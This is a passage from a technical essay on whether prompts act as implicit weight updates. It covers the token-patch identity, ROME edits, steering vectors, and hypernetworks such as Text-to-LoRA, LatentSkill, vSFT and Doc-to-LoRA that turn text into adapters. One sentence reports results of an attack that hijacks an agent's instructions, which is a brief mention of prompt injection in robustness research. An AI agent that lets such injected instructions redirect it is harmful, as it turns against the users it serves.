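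Deutch and colleagues identify a more basic mismatch. A prompt affects each layer only through that layer and the ones before it, while a layer's gradient also depends on all the later layers, because they determine how a change in its output affects the loss. To remove the mismatch, they turned each layer's output into a next-token prediction and used the prediction error to update only that layer. Averaged over all six datasets, the cosine similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention scores. These values are still low, and they caution that the method's larger gradients might explain part of the gain.

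Token-patches differ from fine-tuning updates in the same way. Changing the weights of a model's last block changes the gradient for its first block but not the first block's patch. In a deep model, the patches therefore can't in general be the steps that ordinary fine-tuning would take. Dherin and colleagues couldn't have seen this in their comparison with SGD, because their model had only one block.

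## Does the identity explain how a model learns from its prompt?

In an earlier abstract, Dherin and colleagues suggested that the implicit weight change may be the reason language models can learn from a prompt. In the June 2026 version, they write only that it "may help explain why". Even this weaker claim is open to the objection that the theorem may only restate a prompt's effect in different notation, without explaining the learning.

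### The algebra works for any two vectors

The proof uses only two vectors, attention's output a without the context and its output a_C with the context. If a isn't zero, we can add a rank-one matrix to W so that the new matrix maps a to Wa_C, wherever the two vectors came from. Innocenti and Achour note that their general formula gives a rank-one update for any pair of inputs to the MLP.

Adding (t − Wa)aᵀ / |a|² to W changes the product Wa to t for any vector t, even one that doesn't come from a context. A patch can therefore make the model continue "cheese" with "fromage" or with an unrelated word such as "Tuesday", provided that some value of the product leads to that word.

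Even a useless context has an exact patch. In the running example, W has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and attention outputs a = (3, 4) for the query alone. Suppose a page of random characters before the query changes attention's output to (2, 5). The change d is (−1, 1), so Wd is (1, 1) and both rows of the patch are (0.12, 0.16). The patched matrix maps (3, 4) to (12, 5), exactly as W maps (2, 5), although the model has learned nothing from the random characters.

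The theorem therefore holds whether or not a model can learn from its context. An explanation of in-context learning should account for this difference between models, such as why examples help a trained model but not an untrained one.

Another problem is that the patch for the French prompt can be calculated only after attention has produced d, which it does by finding the worked example and combining it with "cheese". The reason d makes "fromage" likely must therefore lie in attention's weights and the training that set them. Once d is known, the original model computes W(a + d) = Wa + Wd, and the patch only rewrites Wd as Ma.

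The blogger kosti points out in *Paper notes* that in one dimension, the update is the relative change in attention's output multiplied by W. If the context raises the input by a quarter, the weight has to rise by a quarter too, but the identity doesn't explain why the context raised the input.

Public criticism of the theorem appears to be mostly in short blog posts, which focus on its scope. In *In-Context Learning Demystified?*, Innocenti (2025) praised the result and its "remarkably simple" derivation, but listed the restriction to one block and one generated token as limitations. In *Literature Review*, another blogger, jeybird248, objected to the toy tasks and doubted that the theory would fit ordinary prompts, which are less structured than regression examples.

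Goldwaser and colleagues' theorem for whole Gemma models resolves much of this criticism. But the objection that the identity is only a restatement still applies, because the theorem holds for ordinary prompts for the same reason it holds for strings of random characters.

### Minimal size does not identify the real update

The patch is also one of many that would work. A rank-one matrix has the form uwᵀ, and it sends a to (w·a)u. For this to equal Wd, u must be Wd / (w·a). The rank-one patches are therefore exactly the matrices

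(Wd)wᵀ / (w·a),

where w is any vector that isn't orthogonal to a. As kosti notes, adding any matrix B with Ba = 0 gives yet another solution, usually of higher rank.

The minimal patch is the member of this family in which w points along a. Requiring minimal size picks out a single patch that any researcher can reproduce, but it doesn't show that the model uses that patch.

One reason is that the smallest patch depends on how we write the model down. Many models multiply each entry of the MLP's input by a learned scale before applying W. Doubling the first entry of the scale and halving the first column of W leaves the model's output unchanged for every prompt. In the running example, this turns a into (6, 4). The smallest patch for the rewritten model, converted back to the original coordinates, has w = (3, 1) instead of (3, 4).

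The two patches have the same effect on the original query but not on others. For the input (4, −3), the original patch adds nothing, while the converted one adds about (−2.1, −1.4). Two models that behave identically can therefore have smallest patches with different effects on a new query, so behaviour alone can't determine which patch to choose.

Goldwaser and colleagues prefer rank-one changes as the most minimal and the easiest to interpret, and they spread the patches over many layers to keep each one small. These practical reasons are sensible for a tool, but they aren't evidence about what happens during an ordinary run.

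### What the authors mean by "implicit"

Dherin and colleagues accept much of this. They state that their token-by-token updates exist for any prompt and any weights, even at initialisation. They use "implicit update" to mean that the ordinary run has the same output as a "different computation that is never performed on the hardware".

They compare this to using a continuous dynamical system to study an optimisation algorithm, which moves in separate steps. No computer follows the continuous path exactly, but the continuous equations can be easier to analyse. The comparison suggests that it is fair to judge an equivalent description by whether it makes something easier to predict or understand. For a single query, the token-patch doesn't make prediction easier, because computing the patch already takes a full run on the prompt.

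The context vector d can also be read counterfactually, as the difference between attention's actual output and the output it would have had if part of the context were missing. This gives meaningful causal information, much as disabling a component lets researchers measure its effect. In a deep model, d measures only the missing text's direct contribution at one layer, because the query's vector still carries the text's effect on earlier blocks. Turning d into a weight change adds no further information.

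Dherin and colleagues consider the way each new token changes the context vector to be the most substantial part of the theory, but researchers could also plot those changes without mentioning weights. Dherin and colleagues propose using the changes to detect hallucinations and compare architectures. So far, they have only compared attention with a recurrent network, and attention's averaging could produce the smoother updates they found even without any learning. A stronger test would rank several new architectures by their update sequences and then check whether the ranking predicts how well each learns from context.

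Some of their statements go beyond this defence. In an appendix, they write that rank-one updates "naturally arise as the mechanism by which transformers implement in-context learning". But the updates can't be the mechanism in the ordinary sense if the hardware never performs them. Goldwaser and colleagues are more careful, calling their framework a "descriptive lens" and conceding that their proof "does not imply that the transformer explicitly executes" such an algorithm.

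### Are factual edits the same kind of change?

Dherin and colleagues also argue that two established ways of changing a model's behaviour, rank-one factual edits and steering vectors, act on the same mechanism the model uses to adapt to a prompt. If so, the success of these methods would be evidence that the implicit update is more than notation.

The best-known factual edit is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used to make a model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. They first looked for the parts of the model that matter when it recalls a fact:

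1. They ran a model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal vectors.
2. They ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle". Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights.
3. They repeated the noisy run, but restored one of the recorded vectors at a time. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token, in the 15th layer, recovered 8.7 points on average. In separate tests at that token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6.

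They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts when the model processes the last token of the subject. ROME therefore edits the second matrix of one such MLP, which we can call V. The edit needs a key k, the vector that reaches V at the last token of "Space Needle", and a value v, the output that V should give for it. Meng and colleagues average k over 50 short random texts placed before the subject. They find v by gradient descent, looking for an output that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing its predictions about what kind of thing the Space Needle is. The edit is then

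(v − Vk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k),

where C records how large and how correlated the entries of V's inputs are in a sample of Wikipedia text.

This is the formula for the rank-one family, with k in place of a and v − Vk in place of Wd. Its row vector w is C⁻¹k, whereas the smallest patch would use k. Meng and colleagues use C⁻¹k because they want to disturb the facts already stored in V as little as possible, and a small change to the entries of V doesn't guarantee that.

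We can see the difference by applying their rule to the running example. Suppose the first entry of a typical input has a mean square of 6, the second has a mean square of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. For a = (3, 4), C⁻¹a is (0.5, 4). The resulting patch has a norm of 0.83, compared with 0.72 for the smallest patch. However, its mean squared change to the output on typical inputs is 0.74, about half of the smallest patch's 1.46.

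| | Token-patch | ROME edit |
|---|---|---|
| Where it goes | The MLP's first matrix, in every block (in the basic theorem) | The MLP's second matrix, in one block |
| Target output | Taken from a run with the context | Found by gradient descent on the desired answer |
| Row vector | The MLP's input without the context | C⁻¹k |
| How long it lasts | One token | Every later prompt |

ROME is also tested in a way that the token-patch identity is not. Meng and colleagues checked edits to 10,000 facts, using a paraphrase of each to see whether the edit carried over to new wording and an unrelated fact to see whether it left other knowledge intact. On the original statements, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% before editing.

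### A shared form does not imply a shared cause

Both methods change a linear layer's weights so that it gives a new output for one input vector, and one outer product is enough to do that. Their shared rank follows from this algebra, regardless of what a prompt does inside the model.

MEND, a method from *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), also makes low-rank edits, but for a different reason. It starts with the fine-tuning gradient for the fact to be changed. At a single token, the gradient for a weight matrix is always the outer product of an error signal and the layer's input. MEND uses small trained networks to transform these two vectors into a better edit. The low rank follows from the chain rule, so it would appear for any fact or any model.

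A successful edit is also weak evidence about where the model stores a fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that how well ROME and similar methods worked was essentially unrelated to where Meng and colleagues' tracing method located the fact. ROME often worked in layers other than those the tracing identified. So it isn't clear that ROME acts on the model's usual mechanism for recalling facts, let alone its mechanism for using a prompt.

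*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) shows how an intervention can work through a pathway the model barely uses. In a typical test sentence, Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone. The text stops before the recipient's name, and GPT-2 Small normally predicts "Mary". Replacing a single component of one MLP's activation with its value from a sentence in which the names appeared in the opposite order reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Replacing the MLP's entire activation in the same way slightly increased that preference.

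The MLP therefore wasn't carrying the signal in normal use. The partial replacement had activated a dormant pathway. The researchers found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. This kind of activation change has an equivalent rank-one weight edit, so the same warning applies to weight patches.

A prompt and an edit introduce a fact differently. If the prompt states that the Space Needle is in Paris, attention can copy "Paris" from the text. After a ROME edit, there is no such text to copy. Both might still use the same components later in the model, but their formulas don't show whether they do. To find out, researchers would have to disable the same components in the prompted and edited models and compare the effects.

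### Steering vectors

The claim about steering vectors rests on the bias patch, which adds d to the model's activations. The best fixed version of this patch is the average of d, so *Transmuting prompts into weights* concludes that averaging is a "native" mechanism by which transformers encode instructions. But an average minimises the squared error for any set of vectors, including random ones. This justifies averaging as an approximation and doesn't show that a transformer does anything similar.

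An exact patch also needs a different d for every token, while steering usually adds the same vector at every token. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats this as the main difference and describes prompting as steering whose strength varies from token to token.

Steering and prompting can also give very different results. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering vectors scored 90.8 at making Llama 3.1 8B show personality traits, compared with 87.9 for prompting. For imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. This gap shows that a steering vector can't generally replace a prompt, but it doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ, because a constant vector may be too crude to convey detailed knowledge of a person.

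Work on refusal suggests that steering depends little on changing which tokens the model attends to. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) held all attention scores fixed while steering three families of models, and the steering lost only 8.83% of its performance. It worked mainly by changing the content that attention passes on. A prompt, by contrast, can reach the query only if the model attends to the prompt's tokens. Cheng and colleagues didn't compare steering with prompting, so their experiment doesn't show how much the two have in common once the model has attended to the prompt.

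The best evidence for a common account of in-context examples and steering is behavioural. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats both as ways of shifting a model's belief in a concept. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effect of examples followed an S-shaped curve as their number grew, and steering shifted that curve. The fitted account also predicted results for steering strengths left out of the fit. This supports a shared effect on the model's answers, though two different mechanisms could shift the same belief.

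### Tests that the algebra does not guarantee

Changing a patch and observing the same query wouldn't be informative, because the prediction couldn't fail. If we halve the patch M, the product becomes Wa + Wd/2, just as it would if we halved the context vector d in the original model. This holds for every patch in the rank-one family, and for untrained models.

The most direct test would use new queries. Researchers could compute the smallest patch for "cheese" in the translation prompt, apply it to "bread", and measure whether "pain" becomes more likely. They would need to compare this patch with others from the same family, which all work equally well for "cheese", and with patches from unrelated prompts. If the smallest patch did better, that would be evidence that it captures something about translation.

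A single token-patch will often fail this test, because it can only add multiples of one vector. Static patches have more freedom. They worked on new arithmetic problems but often failed on questions about an invented dictionary that were worded in new ways.

Another test is whether the identity can predict the effect of combining prompts. Dherin and colleagues write the final weights as W₀ multiplied by one matrix for each context token, and suggest that this could become a theory of prompt engineering in which joining texts corresponds to multiplying matrices. If an instruction had roughly the same matrix in every prompt, researchers could use it to predict the effect of a new combination. In their formula, however, each token's matrix depends on all the tokens after it, including the query, so an instruction's matrix may change when the rest of the prompt changes. Researchers could measure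 how much it varies.

Interventions could provide stronger evidence. If the patches for many translation queries share a component that reflects how the model uses the prompt, then removing the matching part of attention's output from the ordinary prompted model should make it worse at translating new words without harming its performance on unrelated tasks. The experiment would need the controls from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, including a comparison with replacing the whole activation, to rule out effects from a dormant pathway.

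## How does a hypernetwork turn a task description into an adapter?

Text-to-LoRA (Charakorn et al., ICML 2025) is a hypernetwork that generates an adapter from a short description of a task. The adapter is meant to be used for every later query. Once trained, the hypernetwork needs no runs on the full prompt, whereas computing a token-patch takes one and fitting a static patch takes many.

### One description's path through the network

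The main target model is Mistral-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion weights in 32 blocks. Text-to-LoRA changes the two attention matrices in each block that compute the query and value vectors, so one adapter consists of 64 low-rank changes.

*LoRA Adapters On Tap*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes a description of a set of mathematical word problems. It begins "This task challenges your problem-solving abilities through mathematical reasoning". The description becomes an adapter in four steps:

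1. A separate pretrained network called gte-large-en-v1.5 turns the whole description into a single vector, its embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings.
2. The system attaches two learned vectors to the embedding. One stands for the block to change (say, the 12th) and the other for the type of matrix (query or value).
3. A small feedforward network processes the combined vector. The same network serves all 64 matrices, and only the attached vectors differ between them.
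4. A final layer expands the result into a long list of numbers, which the system cuts into the two LoRA factors, B and A. For a rank-one change to a 2 by 2 matrix, the list 1, 2, 3, 4 could become the column (1, 2) and the row (3, 4).

The calculations for the 64 matrices don't depend on each other, so the hardware can do them all in one forward pass.

Most of the hypernetwork's weights are in its final layer. At rank 8, the factors for one query matrix (4,096 by 4,096) contain 65,536 numbers, and those for one value matrix (4,096 by 1,024) contain 40,960. The whole adapter, across 32 blocks, has about 3.4 million. *Zhyper* (Abdalla, Frey and colleagues, 2025) lists parameter counts for Text-to-LoRA which imply that the vector entering the final layer has 512 entries. The final layer therefore needs 512 × 106,496 weights, or about 55 million, to produce the factors for one query matrix and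 one value matrix. If it were not shared across blocks, it would need 32 times as many, about 1.7 billion.

Charakorn and colleagues built three variants of the hypernetwork that differ in how much of the adapter the final layer produces at a time. The Decoder's *New method adapts language models without training* gives their sizes.

| Variant | Output of the final layer | Weights in the hypernetwork |
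|---|---|---|
| L | Both factors | 55 million |
| M | One factor, A or B | 34 million |
| S | One row of A or one column of B | 5 million |

The smaller variants need an extra learned vector to specify which piece to produce. *Don't Retrain, Remix* (2026), which used Text-to-LoRA as a baseline for web-browsing agents, describes a version that generates one factor at a time. Its final layer always produces enough numbers for the larger factor, and it discards the extra numbers when generating the smaller one.

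### Two ways to train it

The training data came from Super-Natural Instructions, a public collection of language tasks. Abdalla and colleagues, who reused the setup, report that it sets aside 11 tasks for evaluation and removes 10 that overlap with the test benchmarks, leaving 479 for training. Each training task has 128 descriptions, so the hypernetwork is trained on many wordings of the same task.

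One way to train the hypernetwork is reconstruction. Researchers first train an ordinary LoRA adapter for each task, then train the hypernetwork to output that adapter's weights from the task's description. This second stage does not use the language model.

The other method is end-to-end training, which Charakorn and colleagues call SFT (supervised fine-tuning). It needs no library of adapters:

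1. The hypernetwork generates an adapter from a description c.
2. The language model, with this adapter in place, processes a question x from the task.
3. The loss is −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the adapted model gives to the correct answer y.
4. The gradient passes back through the frozen language model and changes only the hypernetwork.

If H(c) is the generated adapter, the adapted model's output is F(W + H(c); x). Equivalence would require this to match F(W; C, x), the output of the original model with the description in its prompt. But the loss doesn't include F(W; C, x). If the prompted model gets a question wrong, training rewards an adapter for departing from it. Reconstruction training doesn't involve the prompted model either, because its targets are fine-tuned adapters. No theorem guarantees equivalence, so any resemblance between the adapter's effect and the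 prompt's has to arise because both can make right answers more likely. Charakorn and colleagues did train the later Doc-to-LoRA to match the outputs of a model that has the document in its context.

Reconstruction works well for tasks in the library. After training on nine adapters for standard benchmarks, Text-to-LoRA generated copies that matched the originals' scores. It can also compress hundreds of adapters, though Charakorn and colleagues call the compression lossy.

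End-to-end training did better on unseen tasks, averaging 66.3% against 61.8% for reconstruction. The Decoder reports that the researchers attribute this to end-to-end training grouping similar tasks more effectively. This makes sense because separate training runs can produce very different weights for two similar tasks, and reconstruction trains the hypernetwork to reproduce those differences, while end-to-end training allows similar adapters for similar tasks.

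Another problem is that different pairs of factors can produce the same matrix. For example, the column (2, 4) times the row (1.5, 2) gives the same matrix as the column (1, 2) times the row (3, 4). A loss that compares factors can therefore penalise a hypernetwork for a difference that has no effect on the model.

The end-to-end version also improved as the number of training tasks grew, according to a conference poster by Charakorn and colleagues.

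### Scores on unseen benchmarks

The main test used ten benchmarks of reasoning, science, mathematics and coding, none of which were training tasks. The table gives average scores for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Abdalla and colleagues reran the two trained systems and got slightly lower scores.

| Setup | Original figures | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 55.8% | |
| Task description in the prompt | 60.6% | |
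| Three worked examples in the prompt | 61.0% | |
| One adapter trained on all 479 tasks | 66.3% | 65.4% |
| Text-to-LoRA | 67.7% | 66.4% |

With Text-to-LoRA's adapter, the model scored 7.1 points higher than with the task description in its prompt. A static patch that perfectly reproduced the description's effect would have scored 60.6%, the same as the prompt, so the generated adapter must be doing something else. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, putting the description in the prompt lowered the model's score from 71.6% to 67.6%, while the adapter raised it to 85.5% in the rerun.

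Most of the gain doesn't depend on the description. The multi-task adapter, which is the same for every task, gained 10.5 points over the base model, while Text-to-LoRA gained 11.9. Abdalla and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two. Their test compares rankings over only ten benchmarks, so it could easily miss an advantage as small as the 1.4 points between the averages. Training on 479 tasks probably taught both systems general habits, such as answering in the expected format.

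*Zhyper* also suggests that only a small part of the adapter has to depend on the task description. After training, A and B are the same for every task, and the hypernetwork generates only eight numbers per adapted matrix, which strengthen or weaken the eight components of the weight change. It generates 512 numbers per description, compared with 3.4 million for Text-to-LoRA at the same rank. Zhyper still averaged 65.9%, half a point below Text-to-LoRA.

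Hyperdecoders, an earlier method, generates a new adapter for each input, so its weight change can depend on the query, as a token-patch does. It scored 67.3%, about the same as Text-to-LoRA. The two systems differ in other ways, but these benchmarks give no sign that using a fixed adapter for all queries lowers the score much.

Ordinary adapters trained on each benchmark's own examples did better still, averaging 75.8% on the eight benchmarks with a full comparison, against 73.9% for Text-to-LoRA, 71.9% for the multi-task adapter and 60.0% for the base model. Their lead over Text-to-LoRA varies a lot between benchmarks. In the rerun, it was 23 points on HellaSwag (87.9% against 64.9%), where the model has to pick the most plausible continuation of a text. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, Text-to-LoRA scored higher, with 52.4% against 47.9%. HellaSwag's training examples evidently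 contain regularities that a short description doesn't convey.

### Vague and mismatched descriptions

Charakorn and colleagues also gave the hypernetwork descriptions that didn't match the benchmark. The resulting adapters scored lower than those from matching descriptions, which the researchers take as a sign that the adapters are specialised. Vague descriptions also reduced performance. The Decoder reproduces an example in which the base model got a word problem about counting sheep wrong, both on its own and with an adapter from a poor description. With adapters from two precise descriptions, the model got the right answer both times, using different calculations.

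Yet SourcePulse's *text-to-lora by SakanaAI*, a digest of the project's code page, reports that the end-to-end version can generate reasonable adapters even from random descriptions. The two findings are compatible if an adapter has a large part that helps with almost any task and a smaller part that depends on the description. A mismatched description would then spoil only the smaller part. The multi-task adapter's score supports this explanation.

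Any detail of the description that the single embedding in step 1 loses can't reach the adapter, however large the rest of the hypernetwork is. *In-Context Adapter Generation for Compositional Generalization in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) tested this on tasks that combine several skills. With the model Kimi-Audio, a hypernetwork with Text-to-LoRA's design scored 90.99 on average, slightly less than a fixed multi-task adapter (92.02). A version that received the instruction token by token scored 98.35.

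*SHINE* (2026), which describes a hypernetwork for longer contexts, makes the related criticism that Text-to-LoRA's small reused network is a bottleneck. It argues that the network's limited capacity is enough for task descriptions because they mostly elicit abilities the model already has. A document may contain facts that are new to the model or contradict its training, so an adapter for a document has to carry more information.

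### From task labels to written instructions

Text-to-LoRA builds on the 2016 hypernetworks of Ha, Dai and Le and on several later ideas. *Modular Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, describes how later researchers shared one generator across all of a model's layers by adding the layer's position to the generator's input. *Task-Agnostic Low-Rank Adapters for Unseen English Dialects* (2023) generated LoRA adapters from a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that records a dialect's grammatical features, so the system could produce an adapter for a dialect absent from training. *HyperLoader* (2024) used a vector for each task, plus vectors for the layer and the position of the matrix. A written description is more flexible than a feature list or a task vector, because a user can write one for a task that nobody has labelled or measured. *From Instance Training to Instruction Learning* (2024) generated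 adapters from written instructions a year before Text-to-LoRA. It first trained its hypernetwork on ordinary web text cut into three segments. The hypernetwork received the first segment, and the adapted model had to predict the third from the second.

### Adapters for agent skills

Developers often give an AI agent a "skill", a written procedure for a type of task, which normally stays in the prompt at every step of the task. *LatentSkill* (2026) instead uses a hypernetwork with the same architecture as SHINE to turn the skill into a rank-8 adapter. The adapter changes all seven attention and MLP matrices in every block of Qwen3-8B.

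Training has two stages:

1. The hypernetwork receives one of about 171,000 skill documents from GitHub, sometimes with the end cut off. The adapted model has to write out the whole document without seeing it, so the information has to pass through the adapter.
2. The hypernetwork receives one of eight skills, and the adapted model has to reproduce the steps of a stronger model, OpenAI's o3, on tasks that call for that skill. This stage uses 737 complete runs.

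The tests were ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores split into "seen" and "unseen" parts, and Search-QA, a group of question-answering datasets that require searching. The table gives success rates for ALFWorld and the share of exactly correct answers for Search-QA.

| Setup | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen | Search-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 43.6% | 47.0% | 28.1% |
| Skill in the prompt | 52.9% | 56.0% | 32.6% |
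| Skill in the prompt, all weights fine-tuned on o3's runs | 53.6% | 51.5% | 34.2% |
| Separately trained adapter for each skill | 45.7% | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| Text-to-LoRA, retrained on o3's runs | 50.7% | 47.8% | 27.7% |
| LatentSkill | 74.3% | 69.4% | 35.6% |

LatentSkill learned from o3, and the plain prompt did not. But fine-tuning on the same runs (third row) brought little benefit, so o3's help alone can't explain LatentSkill's lead on ALFWorld. The large first stage of training may explain more of that lead. On WebShop, a simulated online shop that supplied no training runs, the hypernetwork scored 18.5 after the first stage alone and 23.9 after both. The base model scored 10.3, or 6.7 with the skill in its prompt. Text-to-LoRA's weak results are less surprising given that it had only eight skills to learn from, compared with 479 tasks in its original training.

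Success depends heavily on the adapter's strength. Scaling the adapter by 0.6 gave the highest success rate on the seen part of ALFWorld, 74.3%, but scaling it by 1.2 cut success to 22.9%, about half the rate with no skill. The 74.3% in the table equals the best result from the nine strengths tested, so it may be slightly optimistic.

The adapter and the prompt also respond differently to changes in the text. Paraphrasing the skills lowered LatentSkill's score on ALFWorld by 6.4 points and the prompted model's by only 2.2. An attack that tries to hijack the agent's instructions hurt the prompted model more, reducing its success rate from 52.9% to 8.6%, while LatentSkill's fell from 74.3% to 38.6%.

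### Adapters from verbal feedback

*vSFT*, from November 2026, generates a new adapter each time an agent fails. A supervisor, which can be the agent's own model or a stronger one, examines the failed attempt and writes a reflection on what went wrong and a skill that might help. The hypernetwork turns the system prompt, worked examples and recent feedback into an adapter that replaces the previous one, and the agent tries again. The agent's context contains only the task and the current attempt.

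The researchers first ran an agent with all this text in its prompt and kept only the successful attempts. They then trained the hypernetwork so that the adapted agent would take the same actions without the text. This comes closer to copying the prompted model than Text-to-LoRA's training does, but the training target leaves out the prompted agent's failures.

With Qwen3-4B as the agent, vSFT beat Reflexion, a method that puts written reflections in the prompt, by 13.9 points in success rate on ALFWorld and 18.2 points on WebShop. It also beat GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, by 8.7 points on ALFWorld and 4.8 points on WebShop. Its training needed only 4% as many attempts as GRPO's on ALFWorld and 10% as many on WebShop.

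The researchers observed that the agent often failed to follow reflections in its prompt, even helpful ones. To isolate the effect, they took tasks that both methods had failed at first and moved the same reflections, word for word, from the prompt into an adapter. They report that the agent then followed the feedback more reliably. If the adapter had been equivalent to the prompt, the agent would have ignored the reflections just as often.

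## How does a hypernetwork turn a document into an adapter?

An adapter that replaces a document has to store the document's facts before anyone knows which ones a user will ask about. Doc-to-LoRA, from the same researchers as Text-to-LoRA, is designed to produce such adapters. Its main target model is Gemma 2 2B, a small language model with a context window of about 8,000 tokens.

### From text to eight rank-one changes

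Text-to-LoRA squeezes its input into a single vector. Doc-to-LoRA keeps a vector for every token at every block of the target model, and builds the adapter in four steps:

1. The unmodified target model reads the document once. The system records the vectors that enter each block, one per token.
2. A smaller network, based on a design called the Perceiver, processes the vectors for one block. It has eight learned query vectors, the same for every document. Each attends to all the document's tokens and gathers a weighted mixture of their contents. The result is eight vectors, whether the document has 50 tokens or 5,000.
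3. An output layer turns each of the eight vectors into one row of A and one column of B. Each vector thus supplies one rank-one change, and together they form the rank-8 product BA.
4. The system multiplies BA by a learned strength for that block and adds it to the last matrix of the MLP, the "down projection".

The hypernetwork uses one Perceiver for all 26 blocks and a separate output layer for each block. It has 309 million trainable weights, and an adapter for Gemma contains about 2.4 million numbers.

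For a long document, the system generates an adapter for each chunk of up to 8,000 tokens and joins them. Suppose the first chunk yields the column (1, 0) and the row (1, 2), and the second yields the column (0, 1) and the row (3, 1). Placing the columns side by side gives B, and stacking the rows gives A. Their product has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), which is also the sum of the two separate rank-one changes. In general, K chunks give

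ΔW = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B_K A_K,

with a rank of up to 8K. The adapter can therefore grow with the document although the hypernetwork's output stays the same size. The drawback is that the system encodes each chunk without the others, and a sum does not record their order. If the second chunk begins "She resigned in May", nothing from the first chunk can tell the hypernetwork who "she" is.

### Training against the prompted model

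Text-to-LoRA's end-to-end training rewards correct answers. Doc-to-LoRA's training rewards agreement with the original model when that model has the document in its prompt. If H(C) is the adapter generated from document C, Charakorn and colleagues minimise the average, over documents, questions and answer tokens, of

KL( F(W; C, x) ‖ F(W + H(C); x) ),

where x holds the question and the answer so far. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, adds up p log(p/q) over all possible next tokens, with p as the prompted model's probability and q as the adapted model's. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the prompted model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the adapted model gives 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

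The loss therefore measures how far the model with the adapter is from matching the model with the document in its prompt, across all queries. Training lowers the average loss over a sample but doesn't bring it to zero, and it doesn't limit the error for a particular new document.

An older method, context distillation, minimises the same divergence by gradient descent, using a set of practice questions and a separate training run for each document. Doc-to-LoRA replaces these runs with a single one that takes about five days on eight H200 processors.

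The training documents were mostly educational web pages, about 900 million tokens in all, plus passages from four question-answering datasets. Together they made about 3.2 million contexts. A larger model, Gemma 3 12B, wrote ten questions about each web page. Gemma 2 2B answered them with the page in its prompt, and the researchers saved its 16 highest scores for each answer token as the target. A slide that Charakorn and colleagues presented at ICML 2026 lists a larger training set of 20 million contexts, with five question–answer pairs for each.

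Halfway through training, the version trained on the saved probabilities reached 81.9% of the prompted model's score on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, compared with 76.3% for the version trained only on the answers' words.

### A planted number, real questions and images

In one test, the researchers hid a sentence such as "The special magic number is 0042" in a long irrelevant text and asked for the number. The hypernetwork had trained on texts of at most 256 tokens, but here it processed the text in chunks of 1,024 tokens. With the resulting adapter, Gemma's retrieval stayed close to perfect up to about 40,000 tokens, five times its context window. With the text in its prompt instead, Gemma failed beyond 8,000 tokens. For a text of 128,000 tokens, Gemma needed more than 12 gigabytes of extra memory with the prompt and less than 50 megabytes with the adapter.

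This test is much easier than answering questions about a document. The researchers trained a simplified hypernetwork specifically for it, using correct answers as targets and always asking the test question, so the hypernetwork only had to learn to pick out one four-digit number and discard everything else. The result does show that one chunk's contribution can survive the addition of dozens of others, provided that the hypernetwork has learned to make the others contribute almost nothing.

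The full version faced ordinary questions on six benchmarks. The scores below measure word overlap with a reference answer.

| Benchmark | Score with the document in the prompt | Doc-to-LoRA's score as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (facts in short passages) | 0.87 | 82.5% |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic on passages) | 0.45 | 65.5% |
| ROPES (applying a passage to a new situation) | 0.75 | 90.6% |
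| 2WikiMultihopQA (combining several articles) | 0.34 | 85.7% |
| MultiFieldQA (long documents from several fields) | 0.39 | 48.1% |
| QASPER (research papers) | 0.38 | 53.4% |

The share of the prompted score that an adapter reaches overstates its effect when the model can guess some answers without the document. *SHINE* reports that Qwen3-8B scored 48.7 on 2WikiMultihopQA with the articles and 27.8 without them, so the model reached 57% of the prompted score without any adapter.

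Doc-to-LoRA is much faster than context distillation, generating an adapter in 0.2 seconds on 2WikiMultihopQA. Distillation with 25 practice questions took nearly eight minutes and reached only 74.5% of the prompted score. Distillation on the test question reached 90.1% in 40 seconds, but it requires knowing the question in advance. Charakorn and colleagues expect ordinary distillation with hundreds or thousands of practice questions to overtake their system.

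The adapter's savings in use are less certain. On the long documents, the prompted model needed about 1 gigabyte of extra memory to answer and the adapted model less than 100 megabytes, though generating the adapter temporarily required 4 to 12 gigabytes on 2WikiMultihopQA. In *Doc-to-LoRA Analysis*, Derehag (2026) timed the released system with four documents per user. With one user at a time, the adapted Gemma model produced text at 0.83 times the speed of the prompted one. With 16 users at once, the adapted Gemma and Qwen3-4B models were respectively 1.09 and 1.66 times as fast as their prompted versions. For short documents, applying the adapter can take longer than reading the text.

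The hypernetwork can also read vectors from a different model than the one it adapts. Charakorn and colleagues trained a version, using only text, that took its vectors from Gemma 3 4B, which can process images, and generated adapters for Gemma 2 2B, which can't. They then gave photographs from ten categories, such as churches, parachutes and golf balls, to Gemma 3, and the adapted Gemma 2 named the right category 75% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Because the categories are very different from one another, the test shows that the adapter carries the general subject of a picture but is weak evidence about finer detail. Changing the encoder also lowered the relative score on SQuAD from 81.4% to 70.5%.

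### Three other designs

Generative Adapter came earlier. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Adapter*, built each weight change from the vectors h of the document's tokens:

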